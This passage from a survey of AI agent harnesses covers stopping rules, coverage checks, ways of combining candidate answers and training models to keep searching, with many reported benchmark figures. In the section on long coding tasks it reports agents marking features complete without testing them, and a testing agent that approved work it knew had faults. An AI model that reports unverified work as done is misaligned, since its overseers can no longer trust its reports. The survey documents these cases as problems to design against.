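B is lighter than C and lasts longer, so the agent can rule out C. It can't choose between A and B without inventing a priority. In CAVEAT, this means the search is incomplete, because one laptop in the shop must be best on both counts.

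Another version had no specification or tool, but its system prompt gave much the same advice. Here are the success rates in shops with all eight selling techniques.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 hard tasks | GPT-5.6 Terra, 20 smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 0% | 11.7% |
| Advice in the prompt | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Specification only | 6.7% | not reported |
| Tool only | 66.7% | not reported |
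| Specification and tool | 80.0% | 66.7% |

The prompt version tests whether any instruction to work longer would have helped as much. It told the agent to search broadly and not to commit "merely because the first acceptable option appears". Those runs took 2.2 times as long as ordinary ones, close to the full harness's 2.6 times, but succeeded far less often than runs with the harness. Longer runs therefore explain only a small part of the harness's gain.

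The two sets of instructions differed, though. Both required the agent to keep the same query, filters and sorting while it went through the results, and to rely on visible evidence that it had seen them all. Only the full harness specified what to quote as proof, either the total number of products or the complete row of page numbers. Some of the tool's apparent effect may come from these more precise instructions.

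The specification alone did little on the hard tasks, because remembering the request correctly doesn't help an agent that never leaves page 1. It is unclear whether the specification added anything to the tool. Each rate in the hard column comes from just 15 runs, so the gap between 80.0% and 66.7% is only two successes (12 versus 10). The gap between 12 successes and the prompt version's 2 is much harder to attribute to chance, although all five tasks used the same store.

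The agent could buy without calling the tool, so the tool is not strictly a stopping gate. The logs suggest that having the tool available led the model to search more widely before using it. A developer could make approval compulsory, but CAVEAT doesn't show how much that would add.

The tool also depends on features of the task that many searches lack. The open web, for example, has no last page to quote. In a real shop, laptops A and B might both be sensible purchases, and a tool that required one best product would need the user to say which preference mattered more. For a cheap purchase, a run that takes 2.6 times as long may not be worth it.

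Smaller models may not manage the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B never succeeded with the ordinary harness and succeeded in only 2 of 48 runs with the full one. The researchers trained it on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate synthetic shop. They then had it attempt some of CAVEAT's laptop tasks, with Sol supplying the right action at each point it reached, including after its mistakes. The resulting model, CAVEAT-27B, succeeded in 11 of 48 runs involving other kinds of product.

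### Checking each part of a question

*HALT* defines coverage by the facts that the answer depends on, since most research questions don't come with a total number of results. The harness starts with a list of claims, one for each step of the question. After each search, a small trained model compares the new sentences with every claim and labels each pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The run may end once every claim has a match.

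For the Philipsburg question, the claims might be that a certain people captured Malakoff, and that the same people reached the Philipsburg area in a certain year. Search-R1's page about the Dutch wouldn't match the second claim, so the run couldn't end with the answer 1631. A vaguer claim, that Philipsburg dates from a certain year, would allow that wrong answer.

The researchers used the check to shorten one agent's runs and lengthen another's. On 78% to 88% of questions, an agent with 3 billion parameters searched until it hit its limit, so the check ended its runs sooner. An agent with 7 billion parameters nearly always stopped by itself, but 51% to 79% of its runs still had an unmatched claim, so the researchers made those runs continue.

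| Benchmark | Searches saved, 3B agent | Accuracy gained, 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45% / 18% | 8.2 / 7.1 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37% / 17% | 2.7 / 2.8 points |
| MuSiQue | 20% / 2% | 4.3 / 3.6 points |

The first figure in each cell uses claims taken from the benchmark's list of supporting facts, which a real system wouldn't have. The second uses claims that a model wrote from the question alone. With the model-written claims, the 3B agent saved fewer searches, but its accuracy fell by no more than the two points the researchers allowed. The 7B agent gained nearly as much as it did with the benchmark's claims.

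On HotpotQA, continuing the 511 flagged runs raised their accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Making the same runs use the full budget of eight rounds gave 31.1%, or about six fewer right answers. Most of the gain in those runs therefore came from searching more. The coverage check was useful mainly for finding the runs that needed more searching and for ending them sooner.

These tests used a small pool of passages that always contained the evidence. When the 3B agent searched all of Wikipedia instead, the check found full coverage on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, even with the benchmark's own claims. Answers to those questions were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% overall. Full coverage was a useful sign that an answer was right, but too rare to be the only way for a run to end. A harness that requires full coverage also needs a budget, and should tell the user when a run ended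 without reaching it.

### When a search has run dry

A harness can also look for signs that further searching has become pointless. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, do this with two numbers that need no judgment from a model:

similarity = words shared by the new query and a recent one / all different words in the two queries

novelty = passages the agent hasn't retrieved before / all passages from this search

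Suppose an agent searches for "French settlement Saint Martin" and then "French settlement Saint Martin date". The two queries contain five distinct words and share four of them, so their similarity is 0.8. If only one of the five passages from the second search is new, novelty is 0.2. One such round may be sensible rewording. When similarity stays high and novelty stays low for several rounds in a row, the harness makes the agent answer with what it has.

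Kausik and colleagues compared this rule with asking the model whether its search had stalled. They used one harness and questions about code repositories.

| What decided when to stop | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | +16.2 points | −39% |
| The model, told to be cautious about stopping | −3.3 points | +159% |
| The model, with a neutral prompt | −5.0 points | −56% |

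The numerical rule did best by far, but this was its most favorable case. Averaged over three harnesses, it raised accuracy by 6.9 points on code, 2.8 on multi-step questions and 1.1 on questions about past conversations. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models may be better at detecting that they are stuck.

This rule only ends runs, so it can't help an agent that gives up too soon. In one of Kausik and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find out who performed at a birthday concert. It searched once, retrieved five passages and declared the question unanswerable, so there was no second query to compare with the first.

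A developer could reverse the rule and reject a "not found" answer until several differently worded searches have found nothing new. Even then, the evidence might exist under a name the agent hasn't tried, as with the gene mutations in SciExplore.

### Judging the evidence without acting on it

Models can recognize that a search isn't producing useful results and still continue. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and sometimes replaced its results with passages from unrelated questions. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the model whether each result was useful. Models called the substituted passages useless 97% to 100% of the time.

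After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the harness made it answer at that point, the model got 114 of the 284 right without having found the evidence.

In the next tests, some prompts also stated the agents' budget of eight actions, and others stated a rule to answer after five useless results in a row. In another version, the harness enforced the rule by removing every option except answering. The table shows success rates averaged over six situations, including a tool that always works, one that never works and several that recover.

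| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% |

Enforcing the rule worked better than stating it for all four models. Stating the budget did about as well as enforcement for three of them and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, so success rates alone don't justify enforcement. But the two approaches also differed in how many searches the models made. With a stated budget, the three smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. Doubling the budget to 16 actions led them to answer at the new deadline and make about twice as many calls to the broken tool, with no gain in success.

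To tell a response to evidence from a response to the clock, Zhang and colleagues compared runs that had reached the same step:

Δ = P(answer now, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer now, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

The model itself judges whether results are useful or useless. An agent that stops based only on how long it has run scores zero, and one that stops because useless results have accumulated scores above zero. With the rule in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored +0.09 and Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.31. Their scores rose to +0.37 and +0.33 when the harness enforced the rule, but enforcement guarantees a positive score because the harness itself makes the agent stop.

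Written advice changed the agents' behavior much less than a check outside the prompt did, both in CAVEAT, where they stopped too early, and here, where they searched for too long. Testing a prompt first is still better, since it takes almost no effort and Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without any help.

As a side effect, the enforced rule often makes the agent answer from memory. This raises scores on trivia but would be a poor choice in medicine or law, where the harness should report that the search failed. The threshold of five also suited these tests, in which a tool that recovered did so after at most three bad results. If a tool took longer to recover, the rule could end the search just before it did.

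### Checklists for long coding tasks

The stopping condition for a large program has to describe the work itself, because finding one particular fact doesn't finish the program. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with coding projects that span many sessions, each starting with no memory of earlier ones. An agent in a later session could see that much of the program existed and declare the project finished.

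To prevent this, an agent in the first session turns the request into a list of features, often more than 200, and marks them all as failing. For a chat program, one entry is a "New chat" button that starts a fresh conversation, along with the steps for testing it. Agents in later sessions work on one feature at a time and mark it as passing once it passes its test. The project isn't complete while any feature is marked as failing.

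The format of the list can affect how well it works. A conference talk summary by AI Engineer (2026) reports that Anthropic's team kept the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. Kausik and colleagues found that plain text outperformed JSON in 10 of 12 comparisons when used for an agent's running notes on what it had learned. The two findings are compatible because a list of conditions should be hard for the agent to change, while notes need constant updates.

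A checklist is weaker if the agent that does the work also marks it as done. Anthropic found that agents often marked features as complete without testing them the way a user would. In a later harness, Anthropic gave the testing to a second agent. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what would count as done, and the second agent then tested the work by clicking through the running program. If the work fell below a threshold on any criterion, the stage failed and the first agent received a list of faults.

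Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a working game with some flaws, at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the harness also included a planning agent that expanded the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

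In early runs, the testing agent found real faults, classed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its standards were acceptable.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the separate stages and ran the tests only at the end. The testing agent was no longer needed for work the new model could do reliably alone, much like the resets built to counter Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early. It still caught faults in the harder parts. Anthropic had first tried to simplify the whole harness at once but couldn't easily tell which parts mattered, so it switched to removing one part at a time and checking what got worse.

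## Combining candidates into a final answer

A gate controls when a run may end, but the harness must still select which answer to return. The simplest method is to use the last one, which ignores any information in the other candidates. In one of the forced runs, this method discarded a correct answer that the model had already given three times.

Shen and Yao found that Qwen3-8B's early answer was right and its final answer was wrong on 18 of 200 MuSR questions. A perfect chooser between the two answers would have raised accuracy from 60% to 69%. On MMLU-Pro, it would have gained 15 questions out of 350, or 4.3 percentage points.

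No real method chooses perfectly, and each can bring back a bias of its own.

| Method | Extra cost | Where position can still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Vote within one chain | One continuation per point in the chain | Every continuation shares the chain's opening |
| Keep the earlier version | One test per version | Ties go to the earlier version |
| Ask independent models | Several other models, when two answers differ | A first answer that never changes goes unchecked |
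| Separate search branches | Several searches | One model reads the branch reports in some order |
| Running summary | One rewrite per search | Early details can drop out, and early errors can stay |

A stronger model may raise accuracy and still favor late answers, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that a method has reduced recency bias. A better test compares how often the method succeeds when only the later answer is right with how often it succeeds when only the earlier one is. Always returning the last answer scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, a gap of 100 points. When Shen and Yao's outside reviewers read the full reasoning on MMLU-Pro, they scored 100% and 26.7%, a gap of 73 points. With summaries of equal length, the gap shrank to 12 points, but overall accuracy fell.

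### Voting within one chain

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, get many answers out of a single chain of thought:

1. The model solves the problem once, always taking the most probable next token.
2. The harness splits the chain wherever a word such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" suggests a change of direction.
3. For each split, the harness gives the model everything up to that point and lets it finish the solution again.
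4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. The harness returns the most frequent answer. In a tie, the answer that appeared earliest wins.

In their illustration, the original chain ends with 50, but the most frequent answer is 96, which is correct.

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. Choosing the most frequent answer instead of the last one raised accuracy by up to 13.3 points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025, or four and three more problems. One model solved two fewer problems, and another solved one fewer. The researchers write that they saw no case where the last answer was right and the most frequent one wrong, but accuracy can't fall without such a case.

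Hammoud and colleagues compared their method only with the last answer of the original chain, which uses far fewer tokens. If a 6,000-token chain has 30 splits and the continuations average 3,000 tokens, the vote uses 96,000 tokens, enough for an ordinary majority vote over 16 separate runs.

The token limit may also have given the vote an advantage. Each call could produce at most 8,192 new tokens, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models tested, averaged about 17,000 on AIME 2024 in Aghajohari and colleagues' experiments. Many of the original chains probably hit the limit. A continuation that started late in such a chain could use up to 8,192 more tokens, so some of the gain may have come from letting the model finish.

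The vote removes the special status of the last answer, but its votes are far from independent. Every continuation includes the opening of the chain, while only one includes the final stretch, so an early mistake can affect every vote. Late text can also gain influence through repetition. If a model writes "Wait" ten times while re-checking a wrong answer, it creates ten splits and probably ten votes for that answer. Splitting the chain at evenly spaced points would reduce this problem.

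The spread of the answers is useful in itself. Hammoud and colleagues measured it as entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a. If eight continuations split 4, 2, 1 and 1, H is 1.75. Average entropy was lower on problems the model got right, so a high value could tell the harness to ask for help. It is an expensive warning, though, since the harness has to generate all the continuations first.

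### Keeping the earlier version

When a model revises a program or a document, the harness can store the best version so far and replace it only when a later one scores higher on a test. This adds little work beyond running the test.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, show why a harness might need such a rule. They had four models revise their own work for 12 turns on 50 tasks in each of three areas, which were programming, mathematics and scientific ideas. Some prompts were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as speed.

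On programming tasks, the stronger models did best on their first attempt. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.0's first version passed the tests on 90% of tasks, but pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn. With vague prompts, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length.

After the first turn, the models received only their previous output and not the task, so a revision could drop a requirement that the model had no way to look up. The decline would probably be smaller in a harness that keeps the task in the context.

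In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose between the first turn and the last, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. When prompted for more detail on each step, Llama ended at 82% and Claude at 76%. An 8B model beating Claude on problems chosen for their difficulty is odd, and the grading model gave Llama's final reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10. These gains need confirmation from a stricter grader. If they hold, a harness that always kept the first version would lose a lot of accuracy in mathematics.

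Javaji and colleagues did not test the rule of keeping the best version. With reliable tests, this rule would have guaranteed that the pass rate on code never fell below its first-turn level. In math, Llama had answered 46 of the 50 problems correctly at least once by the twelfth turn. The rule could therefore have gotten at most 46 right, and reaching that number would require a check that recognizes a right answer when it appears.

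An unreliable check is more likely to accept at least one wrong version as the number of versions grows. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing a weak test and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 wrong programs passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The choice of measure also matters. When the prompt asked for speed, a judge's rating of how well Claude's code suited the size of the problem fell from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10. A harness that tested only speed might have accepted those versions.

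Whether the rule reduces recency bias depends on the test. Unit tests give the same result regardless of which version came first. A model that compares both versions may well choose the later one, as Qwen3-8B did with its own answers, and the harness would then again return the last version. Scoring each version separately against the original request avoids that comparison. Ties still go to the earlier version, so a test that gives good and mediocre work the same score will produce primacy bias.

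A fair comparison would apply the same test to 12 fresh attempts. Fresh attempts may well do better when code gets worse if revised without specific feedback. In DecompGym, however, revision worked better than starting again when the feedback identified the fault.

### Asking other models when two answers differ

Shen and Yao's own method, Disagreement-triggered Independent Arbitration (DIA), calls on other models only when the early and final answers differ:

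1. While the base model reasons, the harness records an early answer at the point where DEER would have stopped, but lets the reasoning continue to a final answer.
2. If there is no early answer, or the two answers match, the harness returns the final answer.
3. If they differ, the harness sends the original question to three other models: DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini. None of them sees the two answers, the reasoning behind them or the other models' work.
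4. If at least two of the three agree on a new answer, the harness returns it. Otherwise it returns whichever of the early and final answers has more votes.

The published rule doesn't cover ties, such as one vote for each answer and one for something else, so a developer has to choose a default. Choosing the final answer would bring back some preference for late material.

In one physics question, DIA recovered a correct early answer that the model had later dropped. When the particles in an experiment have a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of how close they are to the speed of light), a third of them reach the detector wall. The task is to find the factor at which two thirds would reach it. The share that reaches the wall is e^(−c/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor and c is a constant. From the first case, c = 20 ln 3 ≈ 22, so the answer is 22 / ln 1.5 ≈ 54. The model first answered 54,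 but later doubled 20 and answered 40. Two of the three outside models chose 54 and one chose 40, so DIA returned 54.

Shen and Yao tested DIA on seven benchmarks with two base models. DIA called the outside models on about 17% of questions and beat full reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons. It tied one of the other two and narrowly lost the other, both on a math test where the base models already scored near 100%. In each table cell, the first figure is for Qwen3-4B and the second is for Qwen3-8B.

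| Method | Average accuracy | MuSiQue | Tokens relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 70.8% / 72.5% | 59.0% / 64.0% | 1.00× / 1.00× |
| Four models see each other's answers, revise and vote | 72.6% / 74.0% | 61.3% / 62.7% | 3.80× / 3.73× |
| Four models answer and the base model judges | 71.5% / 72.9% | 60.7% / 61.7% | 3.25× / 3.21× |
| DIA | 73.8% / 75.0% | 66.0% / 68.7% | 2.68× / 2.62× |

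DIA's gain for Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond can't come from the procedure as described. The model's two answers differed on about 2% of the 198 questions, or four questions. DIA can change the result only on those four, yet it answered 17 more questions correctly than full reasoning did. The baseline may come from a separate run that happened to do worse. Without GPQA, the average gain for Qwen3-4B drops from 3.0 points to 2.1, while the gain for Qwen3-8B stays at about 2.5.

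DIA used fewer tokens than the other multi-model methods, but the comparison omits two obvious baselines: a majority vote among the base model's own runs, using as many tokens as DIA, and the outside models answering every question by themselves. Llama-3.3-70B has roughly nine times as many parameters as the larger base model, so each of its tokens also takes more compute. Part of the gain may come from giving hard questions to better models.

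When Shen and Yao replaced the three outside models with three new runs of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 54.7% to 24.5% on MuSiQue and from 53.8% to 19.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but by less than five points on MuSR. These drops are consistent with different models making different mistakes, but they would also occur if the outside models were just stronger. When they kept the same outside models and used an 80B base model, DIA still gained 2.5 points on MuSR and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, though these gains represent only five and four questions. Testing a panel of three different models, none stronger than the base model, would better separate the two explanations.

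DIA reduces recency bias on the questions it sends to outside models, because those models get no information about which answer came later. On MuSR, the base model's final answer was right in 16 of the 43 disputed cases and DIA was right in 24, so at least eight of DIA's correct answers must have been early answers or new ones.

DIA doesn't correct a wrong answer that a model settles on and keeps. By the same counts, about 53 of the 72 remaining errors on MuSR were on questions that DIA never sent to the outside models. A developer could also send those models a random sample of undisputed answers to estimate how many errors DIA misses.

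### Why a vote can fail

Shen and Yao explain the value of different models with a quantity they call the truth margin. Suppose the voters are right with average probability p, and a share k of the wrong votes goes to the most popular wrong answer. The right answer can expect a share p of all votes, and its strongest rival a share k(1 − p). The truth margin is the difference:

Δ = p − k(1 − p).

A large enough vote will probably return the right answer if Δ is positive and the most common wrong answer if Δ is negative.

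If p = 0.4 and there are 100 votes, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. When k = 0.8, the most popular wrong answer gets 48 of the 60 wrong votes and wins, with Δ = 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. When k = 0.4, it gets only 24 and the right answer wins, with Δ = 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. The voters are equally accurate in both cases. The right answer wins whenever k is below p / (1 − p), which is two thirds here.

Running the same model more times doesn't change p or k. If its margin on a question is negative, more votes make a wrong final answer more likely. Adding different models can help by raising p or by spreading the mistakes over more answers, which lowers k.

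Shen and Yao looked at questions where a vote among 20 runs of one model had failed. On many of them, every wrong run gave the same wrong answer, so k = 1. But votes fail more often when the mistakes coincide, so the typical k across all questions is presumably lower.

The margin is also a weak guarantee for a panel of three. Shen and Yao show that, for independent votes, the chance of a particular wrong answer tying with or beating the right one is at most e^(−nΔ²/2), where n is the number of votes. With Δ = 0.16, this limit is about 2% for 300 votes but 96% for three. Adding two more outside models didn't improve DIA's results, which were unchanged on two benchmarks and one question worse on a third.

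The same formula shows why DIA hides the candidate answers. Suppose each voter sees a wrong answer and copies it with probability g. The margin against that answer becomes (1 − g)Δ − g, which is negative when g exceeds Δ / (1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.16, copying the wrong answer 14% of the time is enough to reverse the expected result. In one example from the method where models see each other's answers, two of the four models were right at first. Both switched to the same wrong answer after reading the others' work, and that answer won three votes to one.

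### Searching from several starting points

A vote can't return an answer that no run found. In research questions, all the candidates may come from one bad line of search, so a harness may need to maintain competing hypotheses well before the final vote.

HypoSearch, the method in *Explore Before Committing*, first has a model judge whether the next step is clear or several directions look plausible. If several do, the model proposes up to five hypotheses, and each starts a separate search with a limited budget and without access to the other searches' results. For the Philipsburg question, one search might start from the founding of the town and another from French settlement in the region. Each search produces a report of its evidence, the conditions it has verified and whatever remains unresolved. A final model compares the reports and either answers or proposes new hypotheses for another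 round. It is instructed not to rely mainly on a vote, because several searches may have repeated the same mistake.

HypoSearch has one of the fairest comparisons among the methods here because its baselines include five complete runs of the same agent. The table gives accuracy on BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp.

| Model | One run | Majority vote of five | Most confident of five | HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
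| Kimi-K25 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

An ordinary vote achieves most of HypoSearch's improvement over a single run. HypoSearch beats the better of the two baselines by less than two points for every model. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would make the lead one question for each model. The lead was also small on a Chinese benchmark, at 1.0 to 1.7 points.

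The stronger result is that HypoSearch uses fewer tool calls. With Kimi-K25, it made 132.5 calls per question, while the five-run vote made about 205. Even if the two are equally accurate, HypoSearch needs about a third fewer calls. However, it could do worse than a vote when it had only two or three hypotheses. A list that short may leave out the right direction.

Separate branches keep one search from influencing the next, which should reduce both primacy and recency bias while evidence is being gathered. The final model still receives the reports in some order, so shuffling them and repeating the last step would show whether the order affects the answer. This takes very little extra compute because the searches don't have to run again.

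### Running summaries and what they lose

A method that takes less compute is to keep one summary of a long search and update it after every step. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives one model two roles. As the Planner, the model receives only the question and the current summary, and either searches or answers. As the Synthesizer, it is given the new results and rewrites the summary. The harness then discards the raw results, so the context stays short.

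Wu and colleagues used prompts alone to compare IterSynth with ReAct, the ordinary loop that keeps every thought and search result in one growing context. IterSynth raised Claude Opus 4.5's average on four benchmarks from 60.6% to 66.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 43.4% to 47.9%. It made 8 to 10 search calls per question, compared with more than 15 for ReAct. However, each IterSynth round needs two model calls, so it doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens.

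They also trained an 8B model for the procedure. When trained on examples from the same questions and the same teacher model, IterSynth averaged 44.1% on five benchmarks and ReAct averaged 32.6%. This is good evidence that the procedure helps small models. The headline score of 50.7% is harder to interpret because it includes retries on at least three of the benchmarks. If an answer didn't address the question, the harness sampled the step that produced it once more, which gave the agent a chance to keep searching. Without retries on those three, the average would be 46.6%, about the same as the 46.5% of the best earlier agent of that size.

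Wu and colleagues read a sample of the failed runs and found two recurring problems, though they don't report how common either was. First, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the summary sometimes recorded two facts correctly but left out how they were related. In the Philipsburg case, a summary might include that the French captured Malakoff and that settlers arrived in 1625 and 1631, but not which settlers arrived in which year. The agent then can't answer the question, even though it has found all the information it needs.

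The second problem is that an early error can persist in the summary. On BrowseComp, when sources conflicted, the Synthesizer sometimes accepted a page that looked authoritative but was wrong. The agent then interpreted later evidence based on that claim and tended to search for support for it. This is close to primacy bias, and the summary makes it worse by removing the original sources that could have exposed the mistake.

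Rewriting can also favor recent material. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.97, a detail from the latest search has a 97% chance of surviving, while one that goes through eight rewrites has a 78% chance. A running summary can therefore lose minor early facts and keep a major early error in the same run. Nobody has measured the two effects separately in IterSynth, but a developer could test them by planting one fact and one false claim at different rounds.

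The format of the summary may help by labeling which facts are confirmed, so that a plausible name isn't mistaken for a finished answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the question asks when an African author worked as a probation officer. After the first round, the summary names the author as Ken Walibora, gives a source for each confirmed fact and marks the dates as not yet confirmed. Wu and colleagues also suggest recording relations between facts explicitly and checking new evidence for contradictions with the summary.

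### Keeping the disagreement visible

*Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prose summary with a graph. The graph stores each finding with its web address and links it to the claims it supports or contradicts. One agent looks for unsupported or disputed claims and sends other agents to search for the missing evidence. That agent then writes the final answer using only the question and the graph. A wrong early claim can still enter the graph, but a later source that contradicts it gets its own link instead of being lost when a summary is rewritten.

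Averaged over eight benchmarks, Argus scored 5.5 points higher than its search agent alone when it started with one searcher, and 12.7 points higher when it started with eight. Those gains include the benefit of extra searching, so they don't measure how much the graph adds over a good summary.

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, keep rival explanations in a list with weights. Their agent diagnoses technical faults by asking the user questions. In their example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the cause might be the pressure switch or the capacitor that starts the motor. The agent looks for a question that separates the two, such as whether the motor hums or stays silent. After each informative answer, it multiplies the weight wᵢ of each explanation by a factor φᵢ for how well the answer fits, then rescales:

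new wᵢ = wᵢφᵢ / Σ wⱼφⱼ.

Suppose the switch starts with a weight of 0.5, the capacitor with 0.3 and a blockage with 0.2. The user reports a hum, so we multiply these weights by 0.5, 1.5 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the new weights are about 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22, so the capacitor now leads and the switch remains on the list.

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so if the factors are fixed, a late answer counts no more than an early one. In practice a model estimates the factors, and what it has already read may affect its estimates. An explanation added late also misses the earlier updates. A separate reasoning process reads the conversation without seeing the list, and its diagnosis stands unless cited evidence and a further check support a change, so the weights alone don't determine the diagnosis.

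Marozzo and Liò score whether the right cause was ever on the list separately from whether the agent chose it. Like recall and conversion, the two scores show whether the search or the final choice needs work. If the right answer is among the candidates in 80 of 100 cases and the harness returns it in 50, better selection could add at most 30 correct answers.

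## Training models to persist and to know when to stop

Choosing well between candidate answers can't help when none of them is right. The model then has to search better, and a developer who can change its weights can train it to do so.

Training could also, in principle, teach a model to continue only when continuing is likely to help. Rules such as adding an extra round of "Wait" or requiring a search apply to every run, so they use compute on easy questions as well as hard ones, and they can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

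Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably teach models to persist or to know when to stop, partly because a model learns very little from problems it never solves. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained this way answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

### When every attempt fails

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If the reward rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage of attempt i is

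Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and an attempt that gave up after one search counts the same as one that nearly found the answer.

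Models often fail every attempt at a hard problem. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a large math collection. The share depends on the collection, though. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a smaller model failed all 64 attempts on only about 7% of 2,000 competition problems.

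Qu and colleagues tried rewarding more varied text, but this failed because it made the output increasingly random. Adding easier problems also failed, since it mostly improved the model on those problems. They had more success giving the model the opening of a written solution during training, but that requires someone to have written one.

### Continuing from a failed search

*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs only the final answer to each training question. The models look for small details in large images, such as a number on a shipping container. They can zoom in on a region up to ten times before answering.

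Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.5% to 50.0% on the hard questions of the VisualProbe benchmark. Accuracy reached 53.8% after ten training steps, and another 190 steps brought no lasting gain. Another model classified the failures and attributed 75.1% of Qwen's and 85.4% of Gemma4-E4B's to giving up or answering too soon.

Those labels describe how the runs ended and don't prove that more searching would have helped. The training method, Persistent Exploration, tests this directly:

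1. The model searches and gives an answer.
2. The harness compares the answer with the answer key and ends the run if it is right.
3. If it is wrong, the harness deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it, but keeps the earlier search history.
4. The harness adds a fixed text, worded as the model's own reasoning, about lacking decisive evidence and needing to inspect a different region.
5. The harness forces another zoom, then lets the model continue.
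6. This repeats until the model answers correctly or runs out of budget.

Between 18.4% and 28.6% of the attempts that failed at first later succeeded. The share of groups with no right answer fell from 38.0% to 23.0% for Qwen and from 44.1% to 25.5% for Gemma, which gave the models more to learn from in training. Some of these recoveries were probably luck, since a run stops as soon as any guess matches the answer key.

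### Learning from the deleted answers

Deleting a wrong answer also removes it from the run the model learns from. Sarch and colleagues therefore keep each wrong answer as a separate training example. They penalize only the part that led directly to the wrong answer, because the searches before it may have been sensible.

Suppose six of eight runs end with the right answer after their retries. The average reward is 0.75, so a deleted wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.75, even if its run later succeeded. (This ignores some rescaling and the smaller rewards for format and efficiency.) The fixed text stays out of training because the harness inserts it. Training the model to produce that text lowered accuracy across all VisualProbe questions from 70.3% to 63.7%.

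Outside training there is no answer key, so the model also has to learn when to retry. After each training answer, the harness asks whether to accept it or retry, and the model learns to reply "A" or "R". The full training loss has three parts:

L = L(complete runs) + β × L(deleted answers) + λ × L(accept or retry),

where β and λ set the weight of the last two.

When the finished model is in use, the harness prompts it with the same question after each answer. If the probability of "R" is above 0.5 and the model has zooms left, the harness deletes the answer and forces another zoom, as it did in training. The system still depends on a harness, but the model's own judgment now determines when the harness intervenes.

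### What persistence gained and cost

| Qwen3-VL-8B with the zoom tool | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.5% | 51.7% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Same, forced to use every turn | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Standard, with extra attempts from scratch | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Persistent Exploration | 66.0% | 70.3% |

When forced to use every turn, the standard model answered about three more hard questions correctly, but its accuracy on easy ones fell from 73.8% to 68.8%. Persistent Exploration did better than standard training on easy, medium and hard questions. Its overall lead was 7.6 points with a limit of ten zooms but only 1.9 points with a limit of two, so most of the benefit appears only when the model can keep searching.

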